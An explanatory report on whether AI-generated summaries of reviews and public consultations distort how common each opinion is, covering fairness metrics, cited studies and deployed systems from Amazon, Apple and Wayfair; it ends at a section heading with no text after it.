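# Do AI summaries of many opinions misstate how common each opinion is?

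## What does it mean for a summary to distort the balance of opinion?

Opinion summarization condenses the views of many people, such as product reviews or replies to a government consultation, into a short text. A summary can describe those views accurately and still mislead readers about how many people hold each one. Programs have summarized opinions for more than twenty years, at first mostly by joining representative sentences together. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, write new sentences instead and can summarize thousands of opinions at a time. Amazon and Apple show such summaries to shoppers, and British civil servants use a related tool on public consultations.

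In a hypothetical example modeled on a real Amazon listing from The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), a board game has 1,000 reviews. Ten reviewers complain that it is hard to learn, thirty call the rules clear, and the other 960 write only about the artwork or the price. A model's three-sentence summary ends with "However, customers have mixed opinions on ease of use." The reviews support this sentence, since some customers found the game hard and others did not. But a shopper who reads only the summary is likely to think that difficulty is a common complaint, when 1 percent of reviewers made it.

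Here, the base rate of a view is its share of the whole opinion set, meaning all the reviews, comments or records behind the summary. By that definition, the complaint's base rate is 1 percent. Someone could defend the sentence by counting only the forty people who mentioned ease of use, a quarter of whom were unhappy, which is fairly mixed. That narrower figure has its uses, but the forty probably overrepresent people who struggled, because people who learned a game in ten minutes have little reason to write about learning it.

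A minority view is one with a small base rate. A salient view stands out because it is vivid, negative or distinctly worded, whatever its base rate. One reviewer's story of a family evening ruined by the rulebook is both a minority view and a salient one. Researchers also use "information salience" to mean the content that a model treats as most essential, even if that content is dull. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by asking models for shorter and shorter summaries and tracking which questions the text still answers.

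### How a model condenses a large opinion set

The simplest method is to give the model all the reviews at once and instruct it to summarize them. This method doesn't require the model to count anything. *LFOSum* (2024), which deals with items that have over a thousand reviews each, tries it with models that accept very long inputs. It also tries an alternative in which a search step first selects some of the reviews for the model to work from.

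When the reviews do not fit into one input, the model works in batches. *Distilling Opinions at Scale* (2024) describes two versions. In the hierarchical version, the model summarizes each batch and then merges the summaries until one remains. In the incremental version, it keeps a single summary and updates it with each new batch. In both, most of the reviews are no longer in the input when the model writes the final text, so that text can reflect how common a complaint was only if the intermediate summaries recorded it.

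Commercial systems can be more elaborate. Apple describes the one behind its App Store summaries as a chain of models. The first breaks each review into statements that make a single point. Another assigns topic names so that the system can group similar statements. The system then selects topics, mainly by popularity but also for balance and freshness, and picks statements that agree with the app's overall rating. A final model turns these statements into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters. Apple describes no step that tells readers how common each topic was in the reviews.

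### How a summary conveys frequency

Readers can infer how common a view is from four features of a summary: whether the view is mentioned, how much space it gets and where it appears, words such as "some" and "most", and explicit numbers.

Which opinions a summary mentions matters because it has limited space. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) gives the example of a hotel where eight reviewers complain about dusty carpets and five about small rooms. A faithful summary with space for only one complaint would mention the dusty carpets.

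The space and position a summary gives an opinion can also suggest how common it is, though less openly. In the board-game case, one sentence in three is about a subject that 4 percent of reviewers raised. Position can follow a stated rule, as in the analysis of responses to the Scottish Government's *Draft Environment Strategy*, a 2025 consultation, which lists themes from most to least common and explains that it does. Product summaries seldom explain their order, so one shopper may read a complaint placed last, after "However", as an afterthought, while another reads it as the main drawback.

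Words such as "many" can be less precise than they sound, even when the writer defines them. The Scottish analysts, who had 126 responses, published a scale in which "many respondents" means 20 or more, "several" means 11 to 19, "some" means 6 to 10 and "a few" means fewer than five (the scale omits exactly five). Twenty is 16 percent of 126, so most respondents may not have mentioned a theme that "many" raised. The analysts add that "many" does not imply agreement, since many respondents may also hold the opposite view. A language model has no such scale for phrases like "some customers" unless its instructions include one. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, attributed one hotel guest's dislike of the location to "a few reviewers".

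A summary that gives explicit numbers leaves readers the least to guess. Consult, a tool that the UK government's Incubator for AI built for public consultations, assigns each response to one or more themes and shows officials how often each theme occurs. These counts are accurate only if the assignments are. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the tool's themes unchanged for 73 percent of them. Seeing the tool's themes while they judged probably raised that figure. The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so the uncorrected counts were somewhat low by their standard. In a separate test, two reviewers chose identical themes for only 65 percent of responses, so an exact true count probably doesn't exist.

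Counts also depend on where someone draws the line between one view and the next. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models labeled the main argument in each of 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in a food-assistance program. All four told support from opposition about equally well, with average accuracies between 93 and 96 percent. But GPT-5.4 produced 237 distinct themes on average, and Mistral-Medium produced 137. Part of that gap may be differences in wording. Even so, if one model treats a complaint as its own small theme and another includes it in a larger one, the complaint's apparent frequency will differ even though the comments are the same.

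A summary can get one of the four features right and another wrong. For example, it can give the correct figure of ten reviewers in 1,000 and then spend half its length on what those ten went through. Researchers would pass this summary if they checked only the number, but not if they measured how much space each opinion gets.

### Over-weighting, omission and the false middle

A summary over-weights a view when it presents the view as more common than it is in the source opinions, through space, position, wording or numbers. The sentence about "mixed opinions" over-weights the complaint through its wording, because "mixed" suggests a more even split, and through the space it gives the complaint. A summary can also under-weight a view, for example by calling a common complaint rare.

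Omission leaves a view out altogether. It is not always a fault, because three sentences cannot hold everything that a thousand people think, and human analysts also omit things on purpose. Analysts of the responses to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's draft Climate Change Plan 2026-2040* excluded responses that denied climate change from their themes, as out of scope. They said so in their account of the method, so readers know what is missing. Readers of a three-sentence product summary normally cannot tell what the model dropped.

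Blending merges opposed views into a middle view that nobody holds. Suppose half the reviewers love the board game's grim theme and half hate it, and the summary calls the theme "acceptable". DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, argue that a summary of film reviews should reflect the range of critics' sentiment as well as its average, so that readers know when critics disagreed. The average alone doesn't distinguish a film that divided critics from one that left them all lukewarm. Such disagreement is common. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used a model to classify Rotten Tomatoes reviews and found that critics directly opposed each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40 percent of films.

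These errors differ from hallucination, in which a model states something that no source contains. Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with another hotel, where five reviewers found the rooms small and three found them large. The statement that the rooms were large counts as factual because three reviewers made it, while a statement about a burst pipe that no reviewer reported would not. A check for hallucination tests whether at least one source supports each statement, so the sentence about mixed opinions passes. Blending is closer to hallucination because no reviewer called the theme acceptable, though someone could defend the word as a fair average.

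A distorted summary also differs from base-rate neglect, a well-known error of human judgment. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* defines this error as people's tendency to ignore base rates in favor of other information, such as details about the individual case, instead of combining the two. In the classic problem, people read a description of one person from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and estimate the chance that this person is an engineer. Those who commit the fallacy rely on the description and ignore the proportions they were given, whereas the shopper with the three-sentence summary never received the proportions.

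### Reviewers are not the public

Even a summary that perfectly matched its set of opinions would describe only the people who chose to write. Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl analyzed over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. According to Columbia Business School, they found that people with favorable opinions of a product were much more likely to post a review than people with negative or moderate ones. Consultations attract different contributors. Of the 126 responses to the draft environment strategy, 101 came from organizations, and the largest group of these worked on the environment and sustainability. The climate plan's analysts warn that the responses they studied do not represent the overall population.

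In the board game example, 1 percent of reviewers complained about the rules. The share of buyers who struggled with them could well be higher if disappointed buyers tend not to write reviews. A summary that exaggerated the complaint might then be closer to the truth about buyers, but only by luck, because the reviews contain no information on how many people stayed silent or why. Even a faithful summary can't correct for this, so it is fair to judge a summary only against the opinions it summarizes and to treat the question of who gave those opinions as a separate problem.

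### Two rival expectations

Language models might plausibly either overstate or understate how common minority views are. They might overstate striking ones because a vivid complaint is easy to pick out of a thousand bland compliments, and because a paragraph with one sentence of criticism looks balanced whether or not the criticism was common. Some evidence supports this. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most frequent change of tone in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. It occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo and in 21 percent of those by the small model Phi-3-mini. However, these models are now old, and a summary can become more neutral by weakening praise without giving complaints more weight.

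The opposite guess is that models underrepresent minority opinions because they reproduce what is typical of their input. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) and asked participants whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one. Summaries by every model in the comparison represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Summaries can also underrepresent complaints. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared AI summaries for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor with the underlying reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The scale may account for part of that gap, because a single, mostly favorable paragraph can score near the top even if it mentions complaints, while every hostile review lowers the average. The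 tendency also varies between models. Aghaebe and colleagues found that some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well, while weaker ones did not.

Both guesses can be right about the same model. Apple allows a paragraph of at most 300 characters, which has room for perhaps five or six points. A view with a base rate of 1 percent would get three characters if space were proportional, so the model must either over-weight it, giving it perhaps a fifth of the paragraph, or omit it. Whether researchers report inflation or loss will therefore depend partly on whether they measured which views were mentioned, how much space each one got, or how common the wording implied each one was.

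## How is the distortion measured, and what counts as a fair share?

Measuring how much a summary distorts opinion requires a standard for what a fair summary would look like. Different measures use different standards, so the same summary can be fair by one and distorted by another.

Suppose eight people review a pair of headphones. Six reviews are positive, with five praising the sound and one praising the price. Of the two negative reviews, one reports a broken hinge and the other a late delivery. A model summarizes them all in two sentences of equal length: "The sound is excellent. The hinge can break."

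### Share of space

Under Proportional Representation, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the opinion set. Researchers who work on reviews usually group them by sentiment. A summary is fair if, for every group,

share of the summary's content that comes from the group = share of the reviews that belong to the group

The rule derives from statistical parity, which requires that a sentence's chance of being selected not depend on which group wrote it, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. This was easy to check when programs copied sentences out of reviews. Now that models write their own sentences, researchers either match each passage to the reviews it most likely came from or use a classifier to label its sentiment.

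Negative content makes up 50 percent of the headphone summary, but only 25 percent of the reviews are negative. By Proportional Representation, the summary over-weights the minority by 25 percentage points. A summary that mentioned the price instead of the hinge would under-weight the minority by the same amount, and no summary made of two equal sentences can do better. A poor score may therefore come from the length limit as much as from any bias in the model.

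The score also groups reviews by sentiment, not by view. A quarter of the reviews are negative, but only an eighth of all reviews report a broken hinge. A summary with three sentences of praise and one about the hinge would score perfectly, even though the hinge would get twice its proportional share.

Li and colleagues object instead that proportional shares reward repetition. In their example, 67 percent of reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while 33 percent are negative and divide evenly among four topics. A six-sentence summary would need four positive sentences to match those shares, so it would have to repeat or pad the two main positive topics. It would still score higher on Proportional Representation than a summary that avoids repetition and covers both sides about equally. The objection is weaker for short summaries, since three sentences could match the shares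 by covering both positive topics and one complaint. Li and colleagues add that language models can write "most" or "a few", so a summary can show that a view is widely held without giving it extra sentences.

### Equal chance of coverage

Their alternative, Equal Coverage, depends on how many reviews support each sentence of the summary. A group's coverage probability is the chance that a randomly chosen review from that group supports a randomly chosen sentence. If a group has n reviews and the summary has m sentences,

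group's coverage = (sum of p(review, sentence) over all the group's reviews and all sentences) ÷ (n × m)

where p(review, sentence) is the probability that the review supports the sentence. The same calculation over all the reviews gives the overall coverage. The Equal Coverage value is the average distance between the two across K groups:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |overall coverage − group's coverage|

A value of zero means that every group has the same coverage, and higher values mean a less fair summary.

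If each headphone review either supports a summary sentence or doesn't, the two negative reviews and two sentences make four pairs, of which one matches, so negative coverage is 1/4, or 0.25. The six positive reviews make twelve pairs, of which five match, so positive coverage is 5/12, or 0.417. Overall, six of sixteen pairs match, or 0.375. The two groups differ from this overall figure by 0.125 and 0.042, and the average of those gaps, 0.083, is the Equal Coverage value. The summary under-covers negative reviewers by this measure but over-weights them by Proportional Representation. The results differ because one sentence about the sound covers five positive reviewers who agree, while the two negative reviewers have different complaints and need a sentence each.

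Equal Coverage therefore favors groups whose members raise many different points, and this can reverse the apparent balance of opinion. In an example modeled on Li and colleagues', four of twelve reviews praise one feature, four praise another, and four each make a different complaint. A summary with one sentence of praise and two complaints gives both groups a coverage of 1/6, which is a perfect score. Yet two-thirds of the text is negative, so a shopper who judged by space would conclude that most buyers were unhappy. In fact, only a third of the reviews are negative, and each complaint appears in only one of the twelve (8 percent).

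Coverage Parity applies the same idea to many summaries at once. For each review, Li and colleagues subtract the overall coverage in its set from the review's own coverage. They then average these differences within each group across the whole collection:

CP = (1/K) × Σ |average difference for the group|

In the headphone summary, the average difference is −0.125 for negative reviews and +0.042 for positive ones. If the next summary had the opposite differences, they would cancel out and Coverage Parity would be zero. Coverage Parity can therefore detect a consistent bias, such as the extra coverage that most of the 13 models in the study gave to negative Amazon reviews, but it misses errors that cancel out across summaries. The result also depends on which products are in the collection, so Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of review sets dominated by each sentiment.

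In practice, support is a probability and not a yes or no. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into statements of a single fact, and a filter removes near-duplicates. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then compares each statement with each review in chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability. (Other researchers estimate coverage from how similar the two texts are in a numerical representation of their meaning.)

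Li and colleagues could not check the entailment model's accuracy on reviews because they knew of no suitable dataset, but one already existed. For *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, Malon (2023) asked crowdworkers whether Amazon reviews supported sentences from human-written summaries, and released the majority judgments on 1,920 review-sentence pairs. The best method in Malon's comparison used the same kind of entailment model. Its accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported pairs, was 80 percent.

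To reach even that accuracy, Malon had to count a review as support whenever the model put the probability of entailment at 4 percent or more. The model evidently gave very low probabilities to many reviews that people considered supportive. Li and colleagues average the probabilities instead of applying a cutoff, so a review that a person would count in full might add almost nothing to coverage. If buyers word praise more vaguely than complaints, part of the measured gap between the groups could come from the entailment model. Li and colleagues also tried two other entailment models. For Coverage Parity on Amazon reviews, the summarizing models' scores correlated well across the entailment models, at 0.73 to 0.94, but on political tweets two of the three correlations were close to zero.

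### What the human validation tested

The choice between the two standards affects results. Li and colleagues computed Equal Coverage and Proportional Representation for summaries by four models on five datasets and found that the two measures were at most weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.32.

To see which measure better matched human judgment, the researchers randomly chose 25 sets of eight Amazon reviews from those where the two measures disagreed about GPT-3.5's summary. Three crowdworkers rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. Their ratings fit Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and Proportional Representation better in 8. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small and the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

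Li and colleagues also drew 5,000 random groups of samples from these results. In 95 percent of the groups, Coverage Parity matched the raters on which sentiment the summaries overrepresented, while a rival measure built on Proportional Representation did so in 5 percent. This gap is much wider than 17 against 8, but all 5,000 groups reuse the same 25 summaries. The figures therefore show that the result is stable under resampling, but they are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate tests would be.

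A bigger problem is that the instructions told raters how to define fairness. Raters had to identify the distinct positive and negative opinions, work out what percentage of each group the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the two percentages were about equal. This rule is close to coverage and ignores how many reviewers held each opinion. The validation therefore shows that Equal Coverage follows the rule better than Proportional Representation does, but not which standard readers would choose for themselves. Li and colleagues claim only that their measures fit their own definition of fairness.

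Their published sample task shows what such a rule can miss. Among eight reviews of a satellite radio, two complain about customer service, one about overheating and one about poor reception. The summary attributes the heat and reception problems to "some" customers and bad service to "one", so the most common complaint appears to be the rarest. Raters could not record this error on their form, which covered only which opinions the summary mentioned.

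Developers can also use these measures to train models, which makes the definition of a fair share matter more. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) tuned three models to improve both Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity. Raters found the resulting summaries fairer than those from a simpler training method in 18 of 30 pairs, and less fair in 9.

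### Are human summaries a better yardstick?

Researchers could avoid defining a fair share by comparing the model's summary with one that a person wrote. Malon doubts that this works, because nobody can remember a large number of reviews and weigh them all correctly. The alternative is a score called opinion prevalence, which needs no human summary. For n summary sentences and m reviews,

opinion prevalence = (1 / (m × n)) × Σ (T × R × number of reviews that support the sentence)

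T and R are normally 1. T is 0 if the sentence is trivial, meaning that it follows simply from having bought the product, as "I wear it" does for a shoe. R is 0 if an earlier sentence already implies the current one. Without these two corrections, a summary could score well by stating the obvious or by repeating the most popular opinion.

The headphone summary scores (5 + 1) ÷ 16, or 0.375. This equals the overall coverage computed above, and the formulas are the same apart from the cutoff and the two corrections. Malon wants the number to be high, while Li and colleagues want it to be equal across groups. Leaving out an opinion can therefore improve opinion prevalence. If the summary left out the hinge, it would score 5/8, or 0.625.

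Malon applied the score to 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each. Three sets of human-written summaries scored between 0.218 and 0.238, which means that fewer than two reviewers supported the average sentence. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored only slightly lower, between 0.179 and 0.193. A program that repeatedly picked the most widely supported remaining sentence, skipping trivial and redundant ones, scored 0.474.

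This doesn't mean that the program's summaries were twice as good, because it chose its sentences with the same entailment model that then scored them. One of its best-scoring summaries opens with "A real find!", which many satisfied reviews would support. Human writers also tend to put several points in one sentence, which makes it harder for any one review to support the whole sentence. When Malon split the input reviews into simpler sentences, the scores of two automatic systems rose to the human range, so sentence structure affects the score. Still, the human summaries scored only slightly better than chance, so a model's resemblance to them is poor evidence that it has the proportions right. Malon expects people to do even worse with more than eight reviews.

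Readers sometimes need a summary to include rare opinions. Malon warns that a summarizer aimed at common opinions may overlook rare dangers, such as a product that catches fire.

### Which standard tests the base rate?

Another standard in the raters' instructions is that a summary should mention each distinct view, however many people hold it. A further possible standard is that any frequency the summary gives should be correct. The table applies both standards, along with share of space and coverage, to the headphone summary.

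| Standard | What a fair summary does | Verdict on the headphone summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of space | Gives each group space in proportion to its reviews | Over-weights negative reviews: 50% of the text, 25% of the reviews |
| Equal chance of coverage | Has equal support from the reviews in each group | Under-covers negative reviews: 0.25 against 0.417 |
| One mention per distinct view | Mentions the same fraction of each side's views | Fair: one of two views on each side |
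| Correct stated frequency | Gives the true number or share of people who hold each view | No verdict, because the text gives no frequency |

Each standard suits a different purpose. Equal coverage suits a public consultation, where people expect to find their own concerns in the report. One mention per view suits an engineer who wants a list of every fault. Justified representation, a compromise from voting theory, includes a group with a shared view only if the group is large enough.

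Two rewrites of the headphone summary show which standards test for a distorted base rate. One reads "Most reviewers praise the sound. One reports a broken hinge," and the other reads "Some reviewers praise the sound. Many report a broken hinge." The first is accurate and the second is badly wrong, but both mention the same views and give them nearly the same space. Equal Coverage would probably not separate them either, because Li and colleagues' method removes reported speech from the summary before scoring it, so "many report" would likely disappear. If such words remained, the entailment model could score even the accurate version lower, because a single review can't establish what most reviewers think.

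Comparing the stated frequency with an actual count is the most direct test of base-rate distortion, because it is the only measure that distinguishes the two rewrites. When a summary gives no frequencies, share of space is a reasonable substitute if readers treat space as a sign of how common a view is and researchers compute it for each view, not just each sentiment. Coverage and distinct mentions test whether views appear at all. A frequency check should be paired with one of these, because a summary that gave one correct number and left out everything else would otherwise pass.

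### Who checks the stated frequency?

Giving a count with each opinion predates current language models. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues developed a method that extracts short "key points" from a collection of arguments and counts how many arguments match each one. *Every Bite Is an Experience* (2021) extends this to business reviews, and its sample summary of 2,662 hotel reviews gives a percentage for every point. Researchers noticed early on that frequency was difficult to handle in ordinary prose summaries. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) reports that human summaries contain phrases such as "a few customers", which its model struggled to generate accurately.

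Even so, most recent evaluations don't test these phrases. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) uses a judge model to estimate what percentage of the opinions in a summary are clearly supported by the reviews, and one supporting review may be enough. *OpinioRAG* (2025) checks whether each highlight's sentiment matches the predominant sentiment in the evidence, which would catch a reversed majority but treat majorities of 55 and 95 percent alike. The score in *FactSim* (2026) is meant to reward summaries that contain the facts reviewers mention most, regardless of how common the summary makes them seem. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) evaluates summaries made from a sample of opinions, measuring how many topics the sample keeps and how closely the summary resembles one made from the full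 set. If the full-set summary misstated a frequency, a summary that repeated the error would score well.

One prompt in *REFER* (2025) has a model compare a draft summary with a table of opinion frequencies, but this comparison is a step in writing the summary, not an independent test of it.

Aghaebe and colleagues score summaries of film reviews for "prevalence calibration". Their judge model, GPT-4.1, reads a film's reviews, labels each opinion as minority, split, majority or unclear, notes where the summary implies the wrong prevalence, and gives the summary a score out of ten. This is one of the few measures that take a summary's wording into account, but the judge estimates the proportions itself from about 94 reviews per film, without being given a count.

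The results give some reason to doubt that the score closely tracks how common each opinion is. In one method that Aghaebe and colleagues compare, the published prompts give the writing model only a favorable or unfavorable verdict on each of seven aspects of the film, not how many critics agreed. Summaries that a small Llama model wrote this way averaged 6.96 for prevalence, slightly above the 6.83 for GPT-5 working from the full reviews. The judge's scores may reflect a general impression of balance.

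The most direct test comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QQSUM*. Their systems answer shoppers' questions with a list of points, each with a number, as in "23 comments praise that the headphone is very comfortable for long hours". The measure, QuantErr, is the average gap between the stated and the actual number of supporting comments:

QuantErr = average of |stated count − actual count|

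When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the points and counts directly from the retrieved comments, its counts were off by 16.6 comments on average. A typical point in the questions Tang and colleagues annotated for training had about six supporting comments. Their own system, which groups similar comments before it writes, was off by 4.2 with a much smaller model. GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so current models may count better.

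The actual counts are estimates. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to match comments to points, and its matches correlated at 0.65 with crowdworkers' judgments. They also counted comments rather than people. The products in their test set have about 73 reviews and 432 comments per question, or roughly six comments per review, so a buyer who mentions comfort three times could add three to the total.

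QuantErr also counts errors of the same size equally, however common the view is. In the earlier board-game example, ten of 1,000 reviewers found the game hard to learn and 700 praised the artwork. Reporting the ten as 40 would be an error of 30, and so would reporting the 700 as 670. The first error makes a rare complaint look four times as common as it is, while the second would hardly matter to a shopper. QuantErr also doesn't record the direction of an error, so it can't show whether models overstate or understate rare views. Measuring that would require a signed error, computed separately for rare and common views.

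## Do AI summaries of reviews give complaints too much weight?

Amazon began showing AI summaries of customer reviews in August 2023, and sellers soon protested that a handful of complaints could dominate them. That December, Spencer Soper of Bloomberg compared dozens of the summaries with the reviews behind them. One summary was for Brass Birmingham, the board game on which the earlier example was based. The game had an average rating of 4.7 stars from more than 500 shoppers, and only four reviews criticized its ease of use. Yet the sentence about "mixed opinions" took up about a third of the summary.

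Soper gives enough figures to compare four products.

| Product and complaint | Ratings | Reviews with the complaint | Share of ratings | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game, hard to use | over 500 | 4 | under 1% | Yes |
| Tennis balls, smell | over 4,300 | 7 | under 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars, rusting lids | over 3,000 | 16 | about 0.5% | Yes |
| Backpack, cheap straps | 21,315 | over 900 | over 4% | No |

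The summaries mentioned the three rarest complaints and omitted the most common one, so something other than frequency determined which complaints appeared. But Soper picked these examples and did not report how often such errors occurred across the dozens of summaries, so the examples can't show that Amazon's summaries generally gave complaints too much weight.

The percentages are also somewhat too low, because they count shoppers who left stars without writing anything, and a summary can draw only on written reviews. If one in ten of the board game's raters wrote a review, the four critics would be 8 percent of the writers. The order of the products would probably still be the same, because the backpack's complaint was at least five times as common as any of the others.

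Sellers' own reports point only toward summaries giving complaints too much weight. Lesley Hensell, a consultant to Amazon sellers, described a client whose product had 1,400 ratings of four or five stars. Its summary included the words "some find the item is of poor quality", although critical feedback made up less than 2 percent of the ratings. In a post on Amazon's forum for sellers, *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, a seller with a 4.6-star rating complained that the AI had repeated an old, harsh review word for word and tagged it as a major problem. But a seller has little reason to protest when a summary leaves a complaint out, as the backpack's did, so these reports don't show which error is more common.

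Amazon's spokesperson replied that the summaries helped customers find products and raised sellers' sales, that the company had heard very few concerns, and that it would keep improving the feature. Higher sales are weak evidence of accuracy, since a summary that hid complaints would probably raise sales too. On the tennis balls' page, shoppers could check the summary by clicking a button marked "smell" to find out how few reviewers had complained about it.

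### How companies build and check their summaries now

*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how Amazon summarizes reviews, based on a document by the company's engineers. Conventional machine learning picks out the keywords that reviewers mention most and classifies each review that mentions a keyword as positive or negative. It combines these classifications to rate each keyword positive, neutral or negative. Small language models then turn the ratings into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords do not affect the summary.

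A verdict on ease of use therefore depends only on the reviewers who mentioned it. If four criticized it and about as many praised it, the verdict would be "mixed", even if hundreds of other buyers wrote about something else. This could explain the board game's summary, although Amazon may have built its 2023 system differently.

The same method can also inflate praise. Amazon sellers who buy fake reviews almost always buy positive ones, which tend to repeat generic merits. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews mention more of the common themes than authentic reviews do, which gives them more influence on the summary. Products with poor grades from RateBud, a service that rates the credibility of reviews, also had more positive summaries than other products with similar average ratings. This evidence concerns suspicious products, and Zhai and Ching did not test whether summaries gave complaints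 their proper weight.

MacRumors' *Apple Explains How AI-Generated App Store Review Summaries Work in iOS 18.4* (2025) reports on Apple's 2025 account of its App Store summaries. Human raters judged thousands of sample summaries for safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness. Groundedness, which is whether a summary faithfully represents the reviews, comes closest to a check on proportions. But Apple gives no scores and does not mention comparing how much a summary emphasizes a complaint with how many people made it. The system also gives low priority to experiences outside the app, such as bad food from a delivery service, so it may omit a common complaint by design.

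*End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, that runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. For each review, the model lists up to five aspects of the product, such as comfort or assembly, and labels the reviewer's opinion of each as positive, mixed or negative. The system merges similar aspects and keeps the five that reviewers mention most. It then gives the model up to 200 reviews to summarize. If there are more than 200, it draws a random sample in proportion to how often each combination of aspect and sentiment occurs.

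A complaint that makes up 2 percent of the mentions should therefore make up about 2 percent of the sample. This keeps the proportions roughly right in the model's input, at least for the five chosen aspects, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the summary preserves them.

Boytsov and colleagues had people compare summaries of reviews for 341 products with the original reviews, which numbered about 50,000. The evaluators found no errors in 84 percent of the summaries. They recorded 27 cases in which a summary left out one or more aspects, and only five in which it exaggerated or understated customers' overall sentiment. These two counts are approximate because the published figures don't quite add up. Nine-tenths of the products were each judged by only one evaluator, after a trial in which at least two of three evaluators agreed on 70 percent of cases.

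These results are encouraging, but the evaluators had no category for a misstated frequency. One Wayfair summary for a blender includes the phrase "some find it a bit loud". An evaluator could pass this phrase after confirming that some customers had complained about noise, whether they were 2 percent of reviewers or 20 percent. The category for exaggeration also combines errors in both directions, so it can't show whether the summaries lean toward complaints.

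By contrast, TripAdvisor's hotel summaries appear too positive, as Quan and Shen scored them as more favorable than the underlying reviews. Some deployed summaries therefore exaggerate complaints, and others omit complaints or exaggerate praise, but no company has published how often each error occurs.

### What happened when researchers controlled the mix of reviews

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews whose sentiment the researchers already knew. They assembled 300 sets of eight Amazon reviews and asked for 50-word summaries. They chose the sets so that negative, neutral and positive reviews each dominated equally often, a very different mix from that in a real shop. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1.

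All 13 models gave negative reviews the most extra coverage. Positive reviews lost the most coverage with 11 of the models, and neutral reviews lost the most with the other two. The overall skew was modest. Measured by Coverage Parity, it ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, compared with 0.141 when the researchers deliberately selected sentences to make the score as unfair as possible.

Some of that skew may not come from the models. Randomly chosen sentences from the reviews also favored negative reviews, with a score of 0.008, the same as Llama 2 70B, the least skewed model on these reviews. Negative reviewers may write more sentences, or the entailment model may detect complaints more easily than praise. COOP, an older system built for reviews, favored positive reviews instead, with a score of 0.048.

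The table shows how much coverage each minority received from six of the models, compared with the average review in its set. A negative number means less coverage than average.

| Model | Negative reviews in mostly positive sets | Positive reviews in mostly negative sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.019 | −0.067 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.049 | −0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.011 | −0.077 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.010 | −0.047 |
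| Gemma 2 27B | −0.005 | −0.076 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.029 | −0.065 |
| Average of the six | −0.014 | −0.061 |

When most of the reviews were positive, five of the six models gave the negative minority less coverage than average, and only GPT-3.5 gave it more. Every model still favored negative reviews overall, because most negative reviews came from sets in which they were the majority. In those sets, all six models gave them extra coverage, between 0.023 and 0.042. Much of the apparent preference for complaints is therefore a preference for the majority, which was stronger when the majority was negative.

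The mostly positive sets of reviews matter more for shoppers because most products have them. In the 11.8 million reviews that Boytsov and colleagues released, at least 74 percent of customers' comments on each of the ten most common aspects were positive. Li and colleagues' breakdown suggests that most of these models would slightly underrepresent negative reviews of an ordinary well-liked product, although they warn shoppers that AI summaries might overrepresent them.

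On average, praise lost about four times as much coverage as complaints did when each was the minority opinion. Only Llama 2 70B showed the opposite pattern. This does not show that summaries inflate complaints, because minority complaints also lost coverage on average.

Even the weaker finding could be partly due to how it was measured. If the entailment model misses vaguely worded praise, a positive minority would seem underrepresented even in summaries that treated both sides the same way.

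The small sets also limit what the study can show about rare complaints. One review in a set of eight is 12.5 percent, while the complaints in Amazon's summaries came from less than 1 percent of raters. A model might give too little coverage to a minority of two reviews in eight and still give far too much to four critics in 500. Coverage also ignores words such as "some" and "many", so it doesn't show whether a summary's wording exaggerated how common a complaint was.

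The direction of the skew also varied with the type of text. All 13 models favored left-leaning tweets and tweets that supported their target, but in news, ten favored right-leaning articles and all 13 favored articles that opposed their target. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found that news summaries by 13 open models overrepresented partisan content and underrepresented the political center.

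### Do summaries follow the ratio of praise to criticism?

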